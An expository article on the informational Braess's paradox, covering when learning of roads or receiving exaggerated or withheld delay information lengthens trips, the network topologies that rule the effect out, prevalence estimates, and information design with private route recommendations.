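The informational Braess's paradox occurs when one group of drivers learns of more roads, the other groups' knowledge stays the same, and the group that learned ends up with a longer journey. It is not a paradox if the better-informed group saves time while the others lose it, since newcomers on a road are expected to slow the drivers already there. *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?* (2024) uses the same definition for drivers with different origins and destinations.

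Braess's original paradox is the special case with a single group of drivers. Opening a new road has the same effect on traffic as telling everyone about an existing road they didn't know about.

The calculation with the hidden shortcut also shows when learning of the shortcut lengthens the trips of the drivers who learn of it. If $m$ drivers don't know about the shortcut and $k$ of them find out together, their trip changes from $85 - m/200$ minutes to $80 - (m-k)/100$, which is longer if $k$ is greater than $500 + m/2$. When 1,000 drivers or fewer don't know, the news can't lengthen the trips of those who receive it. When none of the 4,000 know, it shortens their trips if fewer than 2,500 find out at once and lengthens them if more do.

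Acemoglu and his co-authors also found a case in which no shortcut links two routes. In their example, drivers can go from Start to End directly or through a single junction, with a choice of two roads to the junction and two from there to End. In the table, traffic is in thousands of drivers and each of the original time units is 20 minutes. One group has 3,250 drivers and the other 1,000.

| Road | Minutes with $x$ thousand drivers | Who knows it at the start |
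|---|---|---|
| Start to junction, old road | $15 + 20x$ | the 3,250 |
| Start to junction, quick road | $10x$ | the 1,000 |
| Junction to End, busy road | $26\tfrac{2}{3}x$ | the 3,250 |
| Junction to End, steady road | 40 | the 1,000 |
| Direct road | $20x$ | everyone |

At first, 750 drivers of the larger group go through the junction, and the other 2,500 take the direct road. The smaller group goes through the junction on its own two roads. Everybody needs 50 minutes. Then the larger group learns of the quick road, and 1,500 of its drivers use it to reach the junction. This raises the quick road's time from 10 minutes to 15, so the smaller group switches to the direct road. That road now carries 2,750 drivers instead of 2,500 and takes 55 minutes. The route through the junction also takes 55 minutes, so the news has made the trip 5 minutes longer for all 4,250 drivers.

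The larger group pushed the smaller one off the quick road and onto the direct road, which most of the larger group was using. Braess's original paradox never occurs in a network of this shape, so informing only some drivers can do harm even where informing all of them, or building a road open to all of them, could not.

### Exaggerating the delays

A planner could also leave every road on the map and misreport the traffic. The travel time on a road is the time it takes when empty plus the delay that congestion adds. Suppose a navigation app multiplies this delay by some factor $r$ and shows the result to every driver.

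In the 4,000-driver network, travel time on the wide roads doesn't depend on congestion, so the app always shows 45 minutes for them. Travel time on the narrow roads comes entirely from congestion, so with a factor of 2 the app shows double the real time, and drivers avoid a narrow road once its real time exceeds 22.5 minutes. They use the shortcut until each narrow road carries 2,250 drivers, which happens when 500 drivers take the shortcut, and this is the system optimum.

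| Factor $r$ | Drivers on the shortcut | Trip over the shortcut | Trip by an old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 1.2 | 3,500 | 75 | 82.5 | 75.9 |
| 1.5 | 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 2.25 or more | 0 | – | 65 | 65 |

Exaggerating the narrow roads' travel times by less than 12.5% has no effect, because those roads still look faster than the wide ones. A slightly larger exaggeration reduces total travel time but makes trips on the old routes longer than before. An exaggeration of about 29% or more, which puts at least 1,000 drivers on the old routes, helps everyone.

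The lie would be easy to notice. At a factor of 2, the app shows 90 minutes for all three routes, but drivers on the old routes arrive in 67.5 minutes and those on the shortcut in 45.

Doubling the congestion part works because, on a road that takes $b + ax$ minutes with $x$ drivers on it, one more driver adds a total delay of $ax$ for the others, which equals the congestion part. A driver who sees $b + 2ax$ on the screen takes that delay into account, believing it to be part of the trip. The factor needed to produce the system optimum depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic. It is 5 for the Bureau of Public Roads curve, where the congestion part grows with the fourth power of traffic, so a 10-minute road that takes 11.5 minutes at capacity would have to be shown as taking 17.5.

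### Overestimating and underestimating

These results don't depend on the shape of the network. Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2017) proved in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* that when delay rises linearly with traffic and all drivers see the traffic-dependent part multiplied by the same factor, a factor between 1 and 2 lowers total travel time or leaves it unchanged, while a factor below 1 raises it or leaves it unchanged. At exactly 2, the equilibrium is the system optimum, for any number of origins and destinations.

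A short argument shows why. Drivers who see the truth minimise Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's quantity, which counts the congestion part at half its value. Drivers who see a factor of 2 minimise

$$\sum_a \left(a_a x_a^2 + b_a x_a\right),$$

which is total travel time itself. Here $x_a$ is the number of drivers on road $a$, and $b_a + a_a x_a$ is its travel time. For a factor $r$ in between, they minimise a mixture, with weight $2 - r$ on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's quantity and weight $r - 1$ on total time. Truthful information already makes the first of these as small as it can be. If the exaggeration changes the pattern of traffic, it can't lower that quantity any further, so the change must come from a lower total time. Below 1, the weight on total time is negative, and the same reasoning shows that the total can only rise or stay the same.

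Understating delays can make every trip longer. When 6,000 drivers use the network with the shortcut and have true information, every trip takes 90 minutes. If they see only 80% of the congestion, 5,250 of them take the shortcut and need 112.5 minutes, and the other 750 need about 101. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) treats this kind of false report as an attack, in which someone alters the displayed times to make routes through the most central roads look faster than they are.

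The theorem by Sekar and his co-authors concerns total travel time and doesn't guarantee that every driver gains. On Pigou's two roads, exaggerating delays by a factor of 2 sends half the drivers to the long road, where they still need 60 minutes. The theorem also assumes that all drivers see the same exaggeration. In the 4,000-driver network, if $m$ drivers see doubled delays and the rest see the true ones, all $m$ take the old routes as long as $m$ is at most 3,500. Travel times are then the same as if the shortcut were missing from those drivers' maps. Exaggerating delays to 500 drivers therefore makes those 500 slower, just as hiding the road from them does.

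In some networks, exaggerating delays to a few drivers can increase total travel time. Sekar and his co-authors give an example in which 5% of drivers see delays as twice their true length, and the average trip rises from 2.952 to 2.955 time units. The increase is tiny, but it shows that a theorem ruling out such increases would need conditions on the network.

Too large a factor can also increase total travel time. In another of their examples, all drivers use a road that takes one time unit, and the only alternative takes two and a half times as long. With true information, nobody takes the alternative. When drivers are shown triple the actual congestion, up to two fifteenths of the traffic moves to the slower road to avoid what drivers believe is a worse delay, which raises the total by almost 9%. In the 4,000-driver network, an excessive factor does almost no harm, because it only empties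 the shortcut and leaves everyone with a 65-minute journey.

Sekar and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is at most $4/(4r - r^2)$ for straight-line delays when all drivers share the same factor $r$. This bound is 4/3 with true information ($r = 1$), about 1.07 at a factor of 1.5, 1 at a factor of 2, and 4/3 again at 3. The guarantee is weaker if the factor varies among drivers, and the bound rises to 1.25 when factors range from 1.8 to 2. These are worst-case bounds, and most networks do better.

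They also simulated drivers looking for parking in part of downtown Seattle, on streets shared with through traffic. The drivers could circle for a cheap space on the street or pay more for a garage. Those who overestimated the congestion at the parking places chose the garage more often, which relieved the streets for through traffic. The total was lowest when drivers overestimated congestion by a factor of about 2, and factors up to about 2.5 still improved on accurate estimates. Beyond that, too many cars headed for the garage and delayed the through traffic. Even the largest gain was small, and it came from a model with assumed delay functions, not from observed drivers.

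### Telling drivers how much slower a road is than usual

An app can also influence drivers by what it emphasises. Many apps show both a road's travel time and how much longer that is than when the road is empty. Brown (2022), in *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing*, assumes that some drivers dislike such slowdowns in themselves, so they prefer a steady 45-minute trip to a 45-minute trip on a road that takes 20 minutes when empty.

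That preference has the same effect as exaggerating delays, because a driver who dislikes slowdowns partly disregards a road's fixed time and so gives more weight to its congestion. If the slowdown report leads a driver to discount the fixed time by half, the driver ranks routes as if congestion delays were doubled. On parallel roads where delay rises linearly with traffic, a report that leads no driver to discount the fixed time by more than half never increases total travel time.

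A planner's best report of slowdowns may be false. Brown considers a planner who knows how much the least and most sensitive drivers dislike slowdowns, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows that there is enough traffic to fill all of several parallel roads. The best strength for the report is 1 divided by the sum of those two numbers, where 1 is the truth. If the numbers are 0.2 and 0.6, the planner should overstate slowdowns by a quarter, and the price of anarchy is then at most 1.08. If they are 0.5 and 0.9, the planner should understate slowdowns.

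On other networks, even true slowdown reports can raise total travel time. Brown proves that for every report strength up to the full truth, this happens on some network with some mix of drivers. A planner who doesn't know the network well can't rely on this method.

### Drivers who are merely unsure

Ignorance can have the same effect as deliberate misdirection. If Pigou's drivers couldn't tell which of the two roads was shorter, they would split evenly, and the average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 45.

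In *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on large grids that randomly mix two kinds of road. A slow road always takes one unit of time, and a fast road takes a time equal to the fraction of all traffic using it. Drivers judge each road by a weighted average of its real delay function and the delay function of the other kind. The weight on the wrong kind ranges from 0, when drivers know each road's kind, to one half, when they can't tell the two kinds apart.

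A little ignorance lowered the average trip time for every mix of roads. The best weight on the wrong kind of road was about a third, which brought the traffic close to the system optimum. With that weight, a driver expects a fast road with a share $x$ of the traffic to take $(1 + 2x)/3$ and a slow one to take $(2 + x)/3$. Every route crosses the same number of roads, so subtracting a third from each road's expected time doesn't change which route looks fastest. The remaining times are proportional to $2x$ for a fast road and $1 + x$ for a slow one. In a large grid, each slow road carries very little of the traffic, so drivers in effect see congestion doubled and the fixed time unchanged.

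The largest saving was about 5%, since selfish driving wastes little time on these grids. Drivers did much worse with no knowledge than with full knowledge, because they spread onto slow roads they should have avoided. These are all averages, and a driver whom uncertainty leads onto a slow road may well lose time. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2020), in *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing*, likewise found that less information about congestion tends to lower the price of anarchy for Internet traffic, almost to 1.

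Withholding information can also help by keeping drivers from overreacting to outdated travel times. The times on a screen are always slightly old, so if everyone reacts to them, drivers rush to a road that was empty a few minutes ago, fill it, and then rush back. In a model with two roads, *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion (2021)* shows that when the information is older than a critical age, these swings grow until they cause a traffic jam. If only some drivers see the times, the overreaction disappears. This gain comes from keeping traffic near its equilibrium, whereas hiding the shortcut moves traffic away from the equilibrium of fully informed drivers.

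### News about a highway

In all the cases of misdirection above, someone withholds or misstates a fact, and the gain depends on drivers not knowing this. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that requires no deception. It uses the 4,000-driver network with a shortcut that takes 4 minutes and is usually closed for construction. The text once gives 10% as the chance that the shortcut is closed, but the arithmetic uses 10% as the chance that it is open, and the example works only that way. All drivers know the odds. A driver who finds the shortcut closed loses 4 minutes and continues to End by the wide road.

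Without any news about the construction, nobody tries the shortcut, and everyone needs 65 minutes. A driver who tried it while the others kept to the old routes would need about 44 minutes on the one day in ten when it is open, and 69 minutes on the other nine. The average, 66.5 minutes, is worse than 65.

Now suppose a notice tells everyone each morning whether the shortcut is open. On nine days out of ten it is closed, and trips take 65 minutes as before. On the tenth day all 4,000 drivers take it and need 84 minutes. The notice is accurate and free, yet it raises every driver's average trip from 65 minutes to 66.9.

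Yet each driver would want the notice. The only driver to receive it would save 21 minutes on every open day, or about 2 minutes a day on average. As with the hidden shortcut, news that helps one driver slows everyone down when all of them have it.

Keeping drivers uninformed works only because the shortcut is rarely open. A driver who tries it without news takes an average of $69 - 25p$ minutes, where $p$ is the chance that it is open. Once $p$ exceeds 16%, this average is less than 65 minutes, and drivers start to try the shortcut without waiting for notice.

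## In which road networks do these effects arise?

In Pigou's two-road network, drivers are selfish and one road slows down with traffic, yet closing either road never shortens anyone's trip. Closing a road can shorten trips in the 4,000-driver network because of how its roads connect. Mathematicians have worked out which connections allow Braess's paradox and which allow its informational version.

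### Joining roads end to end or side by side

A series-parallel network has one origin and one destination, and can be built from single roads by joining networks end to end or side by side. Joining two networks end to end makes the destination of the first the origin of the second. Joining them side by side gives them the same origin and the same destination. Pigou's network is series-parallel because it consists of two single roads side by side. The 4,000-driver network without its shortcut is also series-parallel, because it consists of two routes side by side, each made of a narrow road and a wide road joined end to end.

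With the shortcut, the network cannot be built using these operations. If all roads are two-way, a network is series-parallel exactly when no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. In the 4,000-driver network, one route crosses the shortcut from A to B, and the route from Start to B to A to End would cross it from B to A. Mathematicians call two routes with a link between them a Wheatstone network, after an electrical circuit of the same shape.

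Milchtaich proved in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006) that Braess's paradox can occur in a two-way network with one origin and one destination if and only if the network is not series-parallel. *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) explains that the paradox cannot occur in a series-parallel network, however many drivers there are, if the delay functions are continuous and never decrease as traffic increases. Every other such network contains a Wheatstone network and exhibits the paradox for some delay functions and some number of drivers.

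A short argument shows why series-parallel networks are safe from these effects. If an old and a new pattern of traffic have the same number of drivers, a series-parallel network has a route on which every road carried some traffic in the old pattern, and at least as much as in the new one. This is clear for a single road. If it holds for two networks, it also holds when they are joined end to end, because every driver crosses both and the two routes join into one. It also holds when they are joined side by side, because at least one of them had drivers in the old pattern and has no more of them in the new one.

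Now let the old pattern be the equilibrium before a road opens, and the new pattern the equilibrium afterwards. Every road on this route had traffic before the opening, so the route was among the fastest then. None of its roads is busier now, so it takes no longer than it did. Since drivers can still use it, nobody's trip has become longer.

In the 4,000-driver network, every route includes a road that gains traffic when the shortcut opens. Both old routes include a narrow road, where traffic rises from 2,000 to 4,000 drivers, and the third route includes the shortcut, which carried nothing before.

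### Drivers with different trips

Drivers in a real town have many origins and destinations. In *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox*, Chen, Diao and Hu (2016) found exactly which networks never produce the paradox in that case, for both two-way and one-way roads. They define the paradox more broadly, as a new road lengthening the trips between one origin and destination and shortening nobody's.

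A network of two-way roads is immune to Braess's paradox only if the part that each group of drivers can use is series-parallel. A series-parallel network is a chain of blocks, which are pieces that stay connected if any one junction closes. If two groups share a road, they must also share the whole block around it and cross that block between the same two junctions. Within the block, they then behave like a single group with one origin and one destination.

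The three-junction network with queues, in which a new road slowed one group and helped nobody, breaks the rule about sharing. Its roads form a ring, and each group's own network is series-parallel, but one group travels from junction 1 to junction 3 and the other from 2 to 3. The same effect can arise without queues. If the road from 2 to 3 takes 2 minutes for every 100 cars, it takes 30 minutes with the second group's 1,500 cars. When a new 15-minute road opens from 1 to 2, 750 drivers of the first group divert through junction 2, and the road from 2 to 3 then takes 45 minutes. The first group still needs 60 minutes, and the second now needs 45 instead of 30.

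### When queues build up over time

All of these results describe steady traffic. In the bottleneck model, which the economist William Vickrey introduced, queues at full roads grow and shrink over time, so each driver's delay depends on when they set out. Chen, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity in Flows*, proved which networks are immune to the paradox in this model when drivers enter at a constant rate. They count a paradox when closing roads reduces the longest travel time any driver ever has.

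Fewer networks pass this test. Within each piece of a safe network, every junction other than the piece's origin and destination must have exactly one road leading out of it, so drivers choose their route only at the start of the piece. For example, consider a network with a direct road from Start to End and another road from Start to a junction, where two roads lead on to End. This network is series-parallel and safe in steady traffic, but it is not safe with queues because drivers have a choice at the junction. Reversing every road makes it safe with queues, because drivers then choose only where they set out. In steady traffic, reversing every road does not affect whether a network is safe.

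### When learning of a road cannot hurt

In the 4,250-driver network, one group's journeys became slower because the group learned of a road. This network is series-parallel because it consists of two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, with a direct road beside them. The networks that are safe from the informational Braess's paradox must therefore form a smaller class than the series-parallel networks.

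In a linearly independent network, such as Pigou's two-road network, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. Every such network can be built from single roads by placing linearly independent networks side by side or adding one road at either end. Two copies of Pigou's network joined end to end are not linearly independent, because each of the four roads belongs to two routes, but they form a chain of linearly independent networks.

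Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the informational paradox can occur in every network except chains of linearly independent networks. The table applies this theorem and Milchtaich's to four networks.

| Network | Series-parallel | Chain of linearly independent networks | Braess's paradox | Informational Braess's paradox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's two roads | yes | yes | impossible | impossible |
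| Two copies of Pigou's network end to end | yes | yes | impossible | impossible |
| The 4,250-driver network | yes | no | impossible | possible |
| The 4,000-driver network with its shortcut | no | no | possible | possible |

Each link of a chain is a linearly independent network, and the proof first shows that it is enough to study one of them. A driver's time on a chain is the sum of the times on its links, and the traffic on each link is itself at equilibrium. If new information lengthened a group's whole trip, it would therefore lengthen that group's trip on at least one link.

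Suppose that the group that received the news is now slower. The groups and the routes can each be divided into those that are slower than before and those that are not. Everyone in a slower group must have come from a route that is now slower, because they could otherwise have stayed on their old route and lost no time. A group that is no slower cannot now be using a slower route, because it already knew that route and would have become slower too. Every driver now on a slower route therefore belongs to a slower group and was already on one of the slower routes. The slower routes thus carry no more drivers in total than before, and the other routes carry no fewer.

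On parallel roads this is a contradiction, because at least one of the slower roads would take longer without carrying more cars than before. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the contradiction to every linearly independent network by induction on the number of roads, using Milchtaich's result that at least one group in such a network is no slower after the news. In the 4,250-driver network, however, both groups are slower.

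To prove the other half of the theorem, they show that every network outside the class contains one of nine small networks. They give delay functions that produce the paradox in each of the nine, and assume that no driver knows about the larger network's remaining roads, so those roads can be ignored.

### Hiding roads from one group or from two

By the theorem, learning of a road can't lengthen a group's trip on a chain of linearly independent networks, so hiding a road from that group can't shorten it, as long as everybody else's knowledge stays the same. A planner who hides roads from one group on such a network can therefore help only other drivers.

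Hiding different roads from two groups of drivers can still help both groups. If 1,000 drivers cross two copies of Pigou's network joined end to end and know every road, they all take both short roads and need 120 minutes. If the first short road is hidden from half of them and the second from the other half, each short road carries 500 drivers and takes 30 minutes. Every driver then spends 60 minutes on one long road and 30 on one short road, which saves 30 minutes. Each group gains because the other group no longer uses its short road, even though neither paradox can occur in this network.

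This agrees with another of Milchtaich's theorems. A network has some delay functions and traffic for which a different choice of routes would shorten every driver's trip if and only if it contains one of three small networks. One of these is the Wheatstone network, and another is two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end. The networks that contain none of the three are exactly the linearly independent ones. Pigou's two roads form such a network, so no rearrangement of their traffic can shorten every trip.

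Acemoglu and colleagues also treated a special case in which one group of drivers learns of roads it didn't know about, while everyone else already knows every road. This information can lengthen the group's trips only if the network is not series-parallel, as with Braess's original paradox. Therefore, if all drivers are fully informed, hiding roads from one group can shorten that group's trips only in such a network.

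In the 4,250-driver network, the effect of learning about every road depends on what the other drivers already know. Suppose the 1,000 drivers in the smaller group know every road from the start. They take the quick road to the junction and the busy road to End, and need 46 minutes, while the other 3,250 need 58. When the larger group also learns of every road, everyone needs 55 minutes, so the larger group gains 3 minutes and the smaller group loses 9. In the original example, everyone also ended up needing 55 minutes, but the larger group had started at 50.

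*When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?* fully answers the question for two-way roads with many origins and destinations, but leaves the case of one-way roads open. For a network to be immune to the effect, each group's own network must be a chain of linearly independent networks. Groups that share roads must share whole blocks, and each shared block must either be a simple ring or be crossed by those groups between the same two junctions.

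The informational paradox can occur in a ring of roads with just one side doubled. In the paper's example, five units of traffic travel from U to V through a third junction, W. The road from U to W takes $4x$ minutes when it carries $x$ units of traffic, and the only road they know from W to V takes $22 + x$, so their trip takes 47 minutes. Five other units travel from V to W on a second road between those junctions, which takes $10 + 2x$. When the first group learns of this second road, three of its five units switch to it. This slows the second group, so one of its units instead takes a road from V to U that takes no time, and then the road from U to W, which everyone in the first group uses. The first group's trip lengthens from 47 to 48 minutes, and the second group's from 20 to 24.

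The plain ring is safe from the informational paradox but not from the broad version of Braess's paradox, as the three-junction example showed. So when there are several origins and destinations, some networks are safe only from the informational paradox, and others only from the broad version of Braess's paradox.

### How often the paradox occurs

These theorems give the conditions under which harm is possible, but not how likely it is. The streets around two adjacent city blocks already contain a Wheatstone network for drivers travelling between opposite corners, so hardly any town's road network is series-parallel. Whether a new road does harm in a town depends on the delay functions and the traffic, as in the 4,000-driver network.

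In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983), Steinberg and Zangwill derived conditions for the paradox in a general network under "reasonable assumptions" and concluded that it is about as likely to occur as not. This often-quoted result follows from their conditions, not from a count of real roads. More recent calculations on specific kinds of network give far lower figures.

Gregory Valiant and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2006 that Braess's paradox almost certainly occurs in a natural model of large random networks. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026), as the number of junctions grows, it becomes almost certain that, for some amount of traffic, closing some set of roads would shorten trips by a constant factor. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the traffic and the roads can be chosen to suit each network, and many roads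 may be closed at once. The model also places links at random, whereas real streets mostly join neighbouring junctions.

Lu and Miller also calculated what share of the possible new links could cause the paradox, under some choice of delay functions, in each uniform one-way grid up to 100 by 100 blocks. The share peaks at 4.1% in grids about twice as long as they are wide. Square grids smaller than 7 by 7 have no such links. Under any particular delay functions, the share of links that cause the paradox can only be the same or smaller.

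In these grids, a link can do harm only if it takes drivers forward in one direction and back in the other. Such a link saves drivers the fixed time of some streets but brings them to a junction from which the rest of the trip is more congested. If few enough drivers use the link that every street still has some traffic, total travel time rises by the number of drivers on the link multiplied by how much more congestion lies ahead of them at its end than at its start.

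The same rule works in the 4,000-driver network with a 10-minute shortcut. Before the shortcut opens, drivers at B have 20 minutes of congestion ahead and those at A have none. Once it opens, 3,000 drivers use it, and total travel time rises by 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 minutes, or 15 minutes for each of the 4,000 drivers, whose trips go from 65 minutes to 80.

Moreira and Zverovich studied the four-junction network with roads of different classes, from motorways down to local roads. Each step down in class multiplies a road's travel time when empty by $k$ and the delay added by each extra car by $l$. If $k$ and $l$ are equal and greater than 1, the paradox cannot occur for any choice of classes or any amount of traffic. In the 4,000-driver network, the narrow roads are fast when empty but clog easily, while the wide ones are slow when empty and never clog. Equal factors rule out this contrast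 because roads that clog more easily are also slower when empty.

They then drew the classes and the two factors at random, 10 million times for each setting, and recorded how often the paradox could occur at some level of traffic. In the main comparison, where both factors averaged about 5.5, the frequency ranged from 0.003% to 0.85%. When they tested different averages, the highest frequency was 2.9%, with $k$ averaging 9.5 and $l$ averaging 1.5.

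Moreira and Zverovich warn that these are not estimates for real roads, and the assumptions are extreme. If $k$ is 5.5 and there are ten classes, an empty road of the lowest class takes about 4.6 million times as long to drive as an empty road of the highest. Great Britain has about four classes (motorways, A roads, B roads and local roads). With four classes and both factors anywhere from 1 to 10, the frequency was 0.05%. The simulations support the claim that the paradox needs an unusual combination of roads, but they don't show how unusual that combination is in a city, where planners choose new roads for a reason and a map contains thousands of overlapping four-junction networks.

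### Choosing which roads to close

A computer can easily check whether a network's shape permits the paradox. An algorithm can recognise a series-parallel network, or a chain of linearly independent networks, in time proportional to the number of roads and junctions. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Detecting the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2016) gives an efficient test for networks of one-way roads. The shape of a real town's network nearly always permits the paradox, so a planner needs to know which roads to close.

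That problem is much harder, because checking roads one at a time can fail. If the 4,000-driver network had two identical shortcuts from A to B, closing either one would change nothing, since all the drivers would use the other and still need 80 minutes. Closing both would save everyone 15 minutes. In general a planner may have to compare combinations of closures, and the Sioux Falls test network, with only 76 roads, has about 76 billion trillion of them.

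Roughgarden proved that finding the best set of roads to keep is NP-hard, which means that any method that did this efficiently for every network could also be used to efficiently solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. When the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic and all drivers share one origin and destination, keeping every road open makes trips at most 4/3 as long as they would be under the best closures. Roughgarden showed that, if those problems are as hard as believed, no efficient method can guarantee a better ratio on every such network.

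Finding the best roads to close is computationally hard in the worst case, but a computer can still calculate the traffic equilibrium after any given closure. Planners can therefore test a list of promising closures, but they can't be sure the list includes the best one.

### A data centre with fewer paths

Engineers have also removed paths to speed up a data network. An AI data centre links thousands of processors, called GPUs, through switches. The usual design provides many paths between any two GPUs, and a fixed formula assigns each stream of data to one of them regardless of congestion. A newer design called ZCube omits the top layer of switches and gives each pair of GPUs exactly one path.

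*Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, 2026) reports on a cluster of about 1,000 GPUs that runs the language model GLM-5.1 for programmers. After the cluster changed to the ZCube network, with the same GPUs and software, the network cost 33% less and the GPUs processed 15% more work. The 99th-percentile delay before the model begins to answer, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, fell by 40.6%.

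Chen connects this to Braess's paradox but notes that it isn't the paradox in the strict sense, because data streams are not rerouted to the fastest path and the old network never reached an equilibrium. Drivers leave a road when it becomes too slow, while the fixed formula keeps sending data down a congested path. The paradox is impossible with a single path for each pair, since there is no choice of route, but Chen points out that the same is true of switches connected in a line, which would be a terrible network.

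ZCube's gain comes from connecting neighbouring GPUs to different switches, which spreads out their traffic. The GPUs that read users' prompts sit next to each other and send large amounts of data to the GPUs that write the answers. In the old design, neighbouring GPUs shared a few links, which became overloaded while others stood idle. In a simulation with 128 GPUs, a quarter of them sending to the rest, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the old design and 1.33 times in ZCube. With eight large streams between random GPUs, the busiest link carried about 9 times the average load in both designs.

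Chen's measurements come from one cluster and one family of models, and they don't separate the effect of fewer paths from that of better wiring. Fewer paths also make failures harder to handle. When a link breaks, the old design moves data to another path within microseconds, while ZCube needs a central controller to find a detour, which takes milliseconds. Chen considers this a good trade because hardware rarely fails and the software serving the model can repeat an interrupted request.

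## Will drivers follow advice that is not always the fastest for them?

Hiding the shortcut in the 4,000-driver network works only until drivers discover it. Even if drivers know every road and exactly how their navigation app chooses its advice, the app may still have information they lack about today's road conditions. Economists use the term "information design" for the study of who should learn what in such situations.

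The planner's main tool is the private recommendation, which is route advice that may differ from one driver to another. Drivers can ignore the advice, so it has to meet the obedience condition, which requires that a driver who knows how the advice is generated still expects to do best by following it.

### An accident on every second day

In this example, 1,000 drivers again choose between Pigou's two roads, a long one that always takes 60 minutes and a short one that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. On half of all days, at random, an accident adds 90 minutes to the short road. Drivers know how often accidents happen, but only the app has information on whether one has happened that morning.

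If the app shows everyone the true road conditions, all 1,000 drivers take the short road on clear days and the long road on accident days, and the trip takes 60 minutes either way. If it shows them nothing, only a quarter take the short road, because accidents add an average of 45 minutes to it. With 15 minutes of driving, that trip averages 60 minutes, the same as the long road.

Suppose that on each clear day the app picks half the drivers at random and advises them to take the short road, and advises the other half to take the long road. On accident days, it advises everyone to take the long road.

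| What drivers hear | Share on the short road, clear day | Share on the short road, accident day | Average trip, clear day | Average trip, accident day | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | all | none | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nothing | a quarter | a quarter | 48.75 | 71.25 | 60 |
| Private advice, if they follow it | half | none | 45 | 60 | 52.5 |

The last row is the system optimum on both kinds of day. But will drivers follow the advice? "Take the short road" is easy to obey, because the app gives that advice only on clear days, when the road takes 30 minutes. "Take the long road" is harder. Over 200 days, a driver hears it on all 100 accident days and on about 50 of the 100 clear ones. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of an accident:

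$$P(\text{accident}\mid\text{"long"}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} = \frac23$$

A driver who is told to take the long road but takes the short one therefore needs 90 minutes with probability 2/3 and 30 minutes with probability 1/3. That averages 70 minutes, against 60 on the long road, so the driver follows the advice. One in three of these recommendations makes the trip half an hour longer than it would be on the short road, but the driver can't tell which.

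The advice helps everyone compared with telling the truth. On clear days, half the drivers save 30 minutes and the rest take as long as before. Travel times on accident days don't change. Because the app randomly chooses who benefits each time, every driver saves about 25 hours over 200 days.

### How bad the accidents have to be

If an accident adds $A$ minutes, a driver who hears "long" expects the short road to take $10 + \tfrac23 A$ minutes. This is at least 60 only if $A$ is at least 75. If the accident added 70 minutes, the driver would expect the short road to take less than 57 minutes and would ignore the advice.

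The planner can get drivers to follow the advice by giving up a little of the gain. If the app sends 60% of drivers to the short road on clear days instead of half, fewer drivers are told to take the long road on those days, so that advice becomes a stronger sign of an accident. With a 70-minute accident, a driver told to take the long road now expects the short road to take 60.3 minutes and follows the advice. The average trip takes 52.8 minutes, compared with 52.5.

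Accidents must also be frequent enough. If they happen on a share $p$ of days, the even split works only when each adds at least $45 + 15/p$ minutes. Accidents that add 90 minutes must happen at least one day in three, and accidents that happen one day in ten must add at least 195 minutes.

Whether a driver follows the advice depends on how often they think accidents happen. A driver who believes accidents happen on fewer than a third of days will take the short road whatever the app recommends. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies how to design advice for drivers whose beliefs differ.

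The scheme works only if drivers are unsure whether there has been an accident. If there are never accidents, drivers who hear "long" know that the short road is faster, and they switch to it until everyone needs 60 minutes, as on Pigou's original roads. The same happens if a reliable radio station announces every accident, because drivers who hear "long" on a clear morning then know that there has been no accident.

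On any network, drivers who already know the state of the roads learn nothing new about it from advice. They follow advice only if the recommended route is at least as fast as every other, and if that is true for all drivers, the traffic is in equilibrium by definition. In the 4,000-driver network, the shortcut is faster whatever the other drivers do, so no advice can keep drivers off it if they know all the delays.

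### One message for everybody

Road signs and radio bulletins give all drivers the same news. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned the presumption that such systems must reduce congestion. In their model of the morning rush hour, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes, whose capacities vary at random. Telling everyone the exact capacities lowers expected travel costs, but imperfect information may not, because it can lead drivers to change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion.

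In the accident example, a public message doesn't change the average journey time, however precise the message is. After hearing it, all drivers share one estimate of the chance of an accident. They fill the short road until they expect it to take 60 minutes, or avoid it if they expect it to take longer even when empty. Either way, everyone expects a 60-minute journey. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2017) found the same thing in two other examples. Private advice saves 7.5 minutes only because it tells different drivers different things on the same morning.

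Public information isn't always neutral, though. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games* that it is neutral when travel time on each of two roads rises linearly with traffic, drivers' choices leave some traffic on both, and the uncertain event adds a fixed amount of time. When travel time rises along a curve instead, full disclosure is best for some curves and no disclosure is best for others. *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (2014) finds that withholding some information lowers total cost when drivers differ in how quickly they react or how much they dislike risk. In a laboratory, *Congestion Information and Efficiency* found that informing everybody was harmful at first but helped in the long run.

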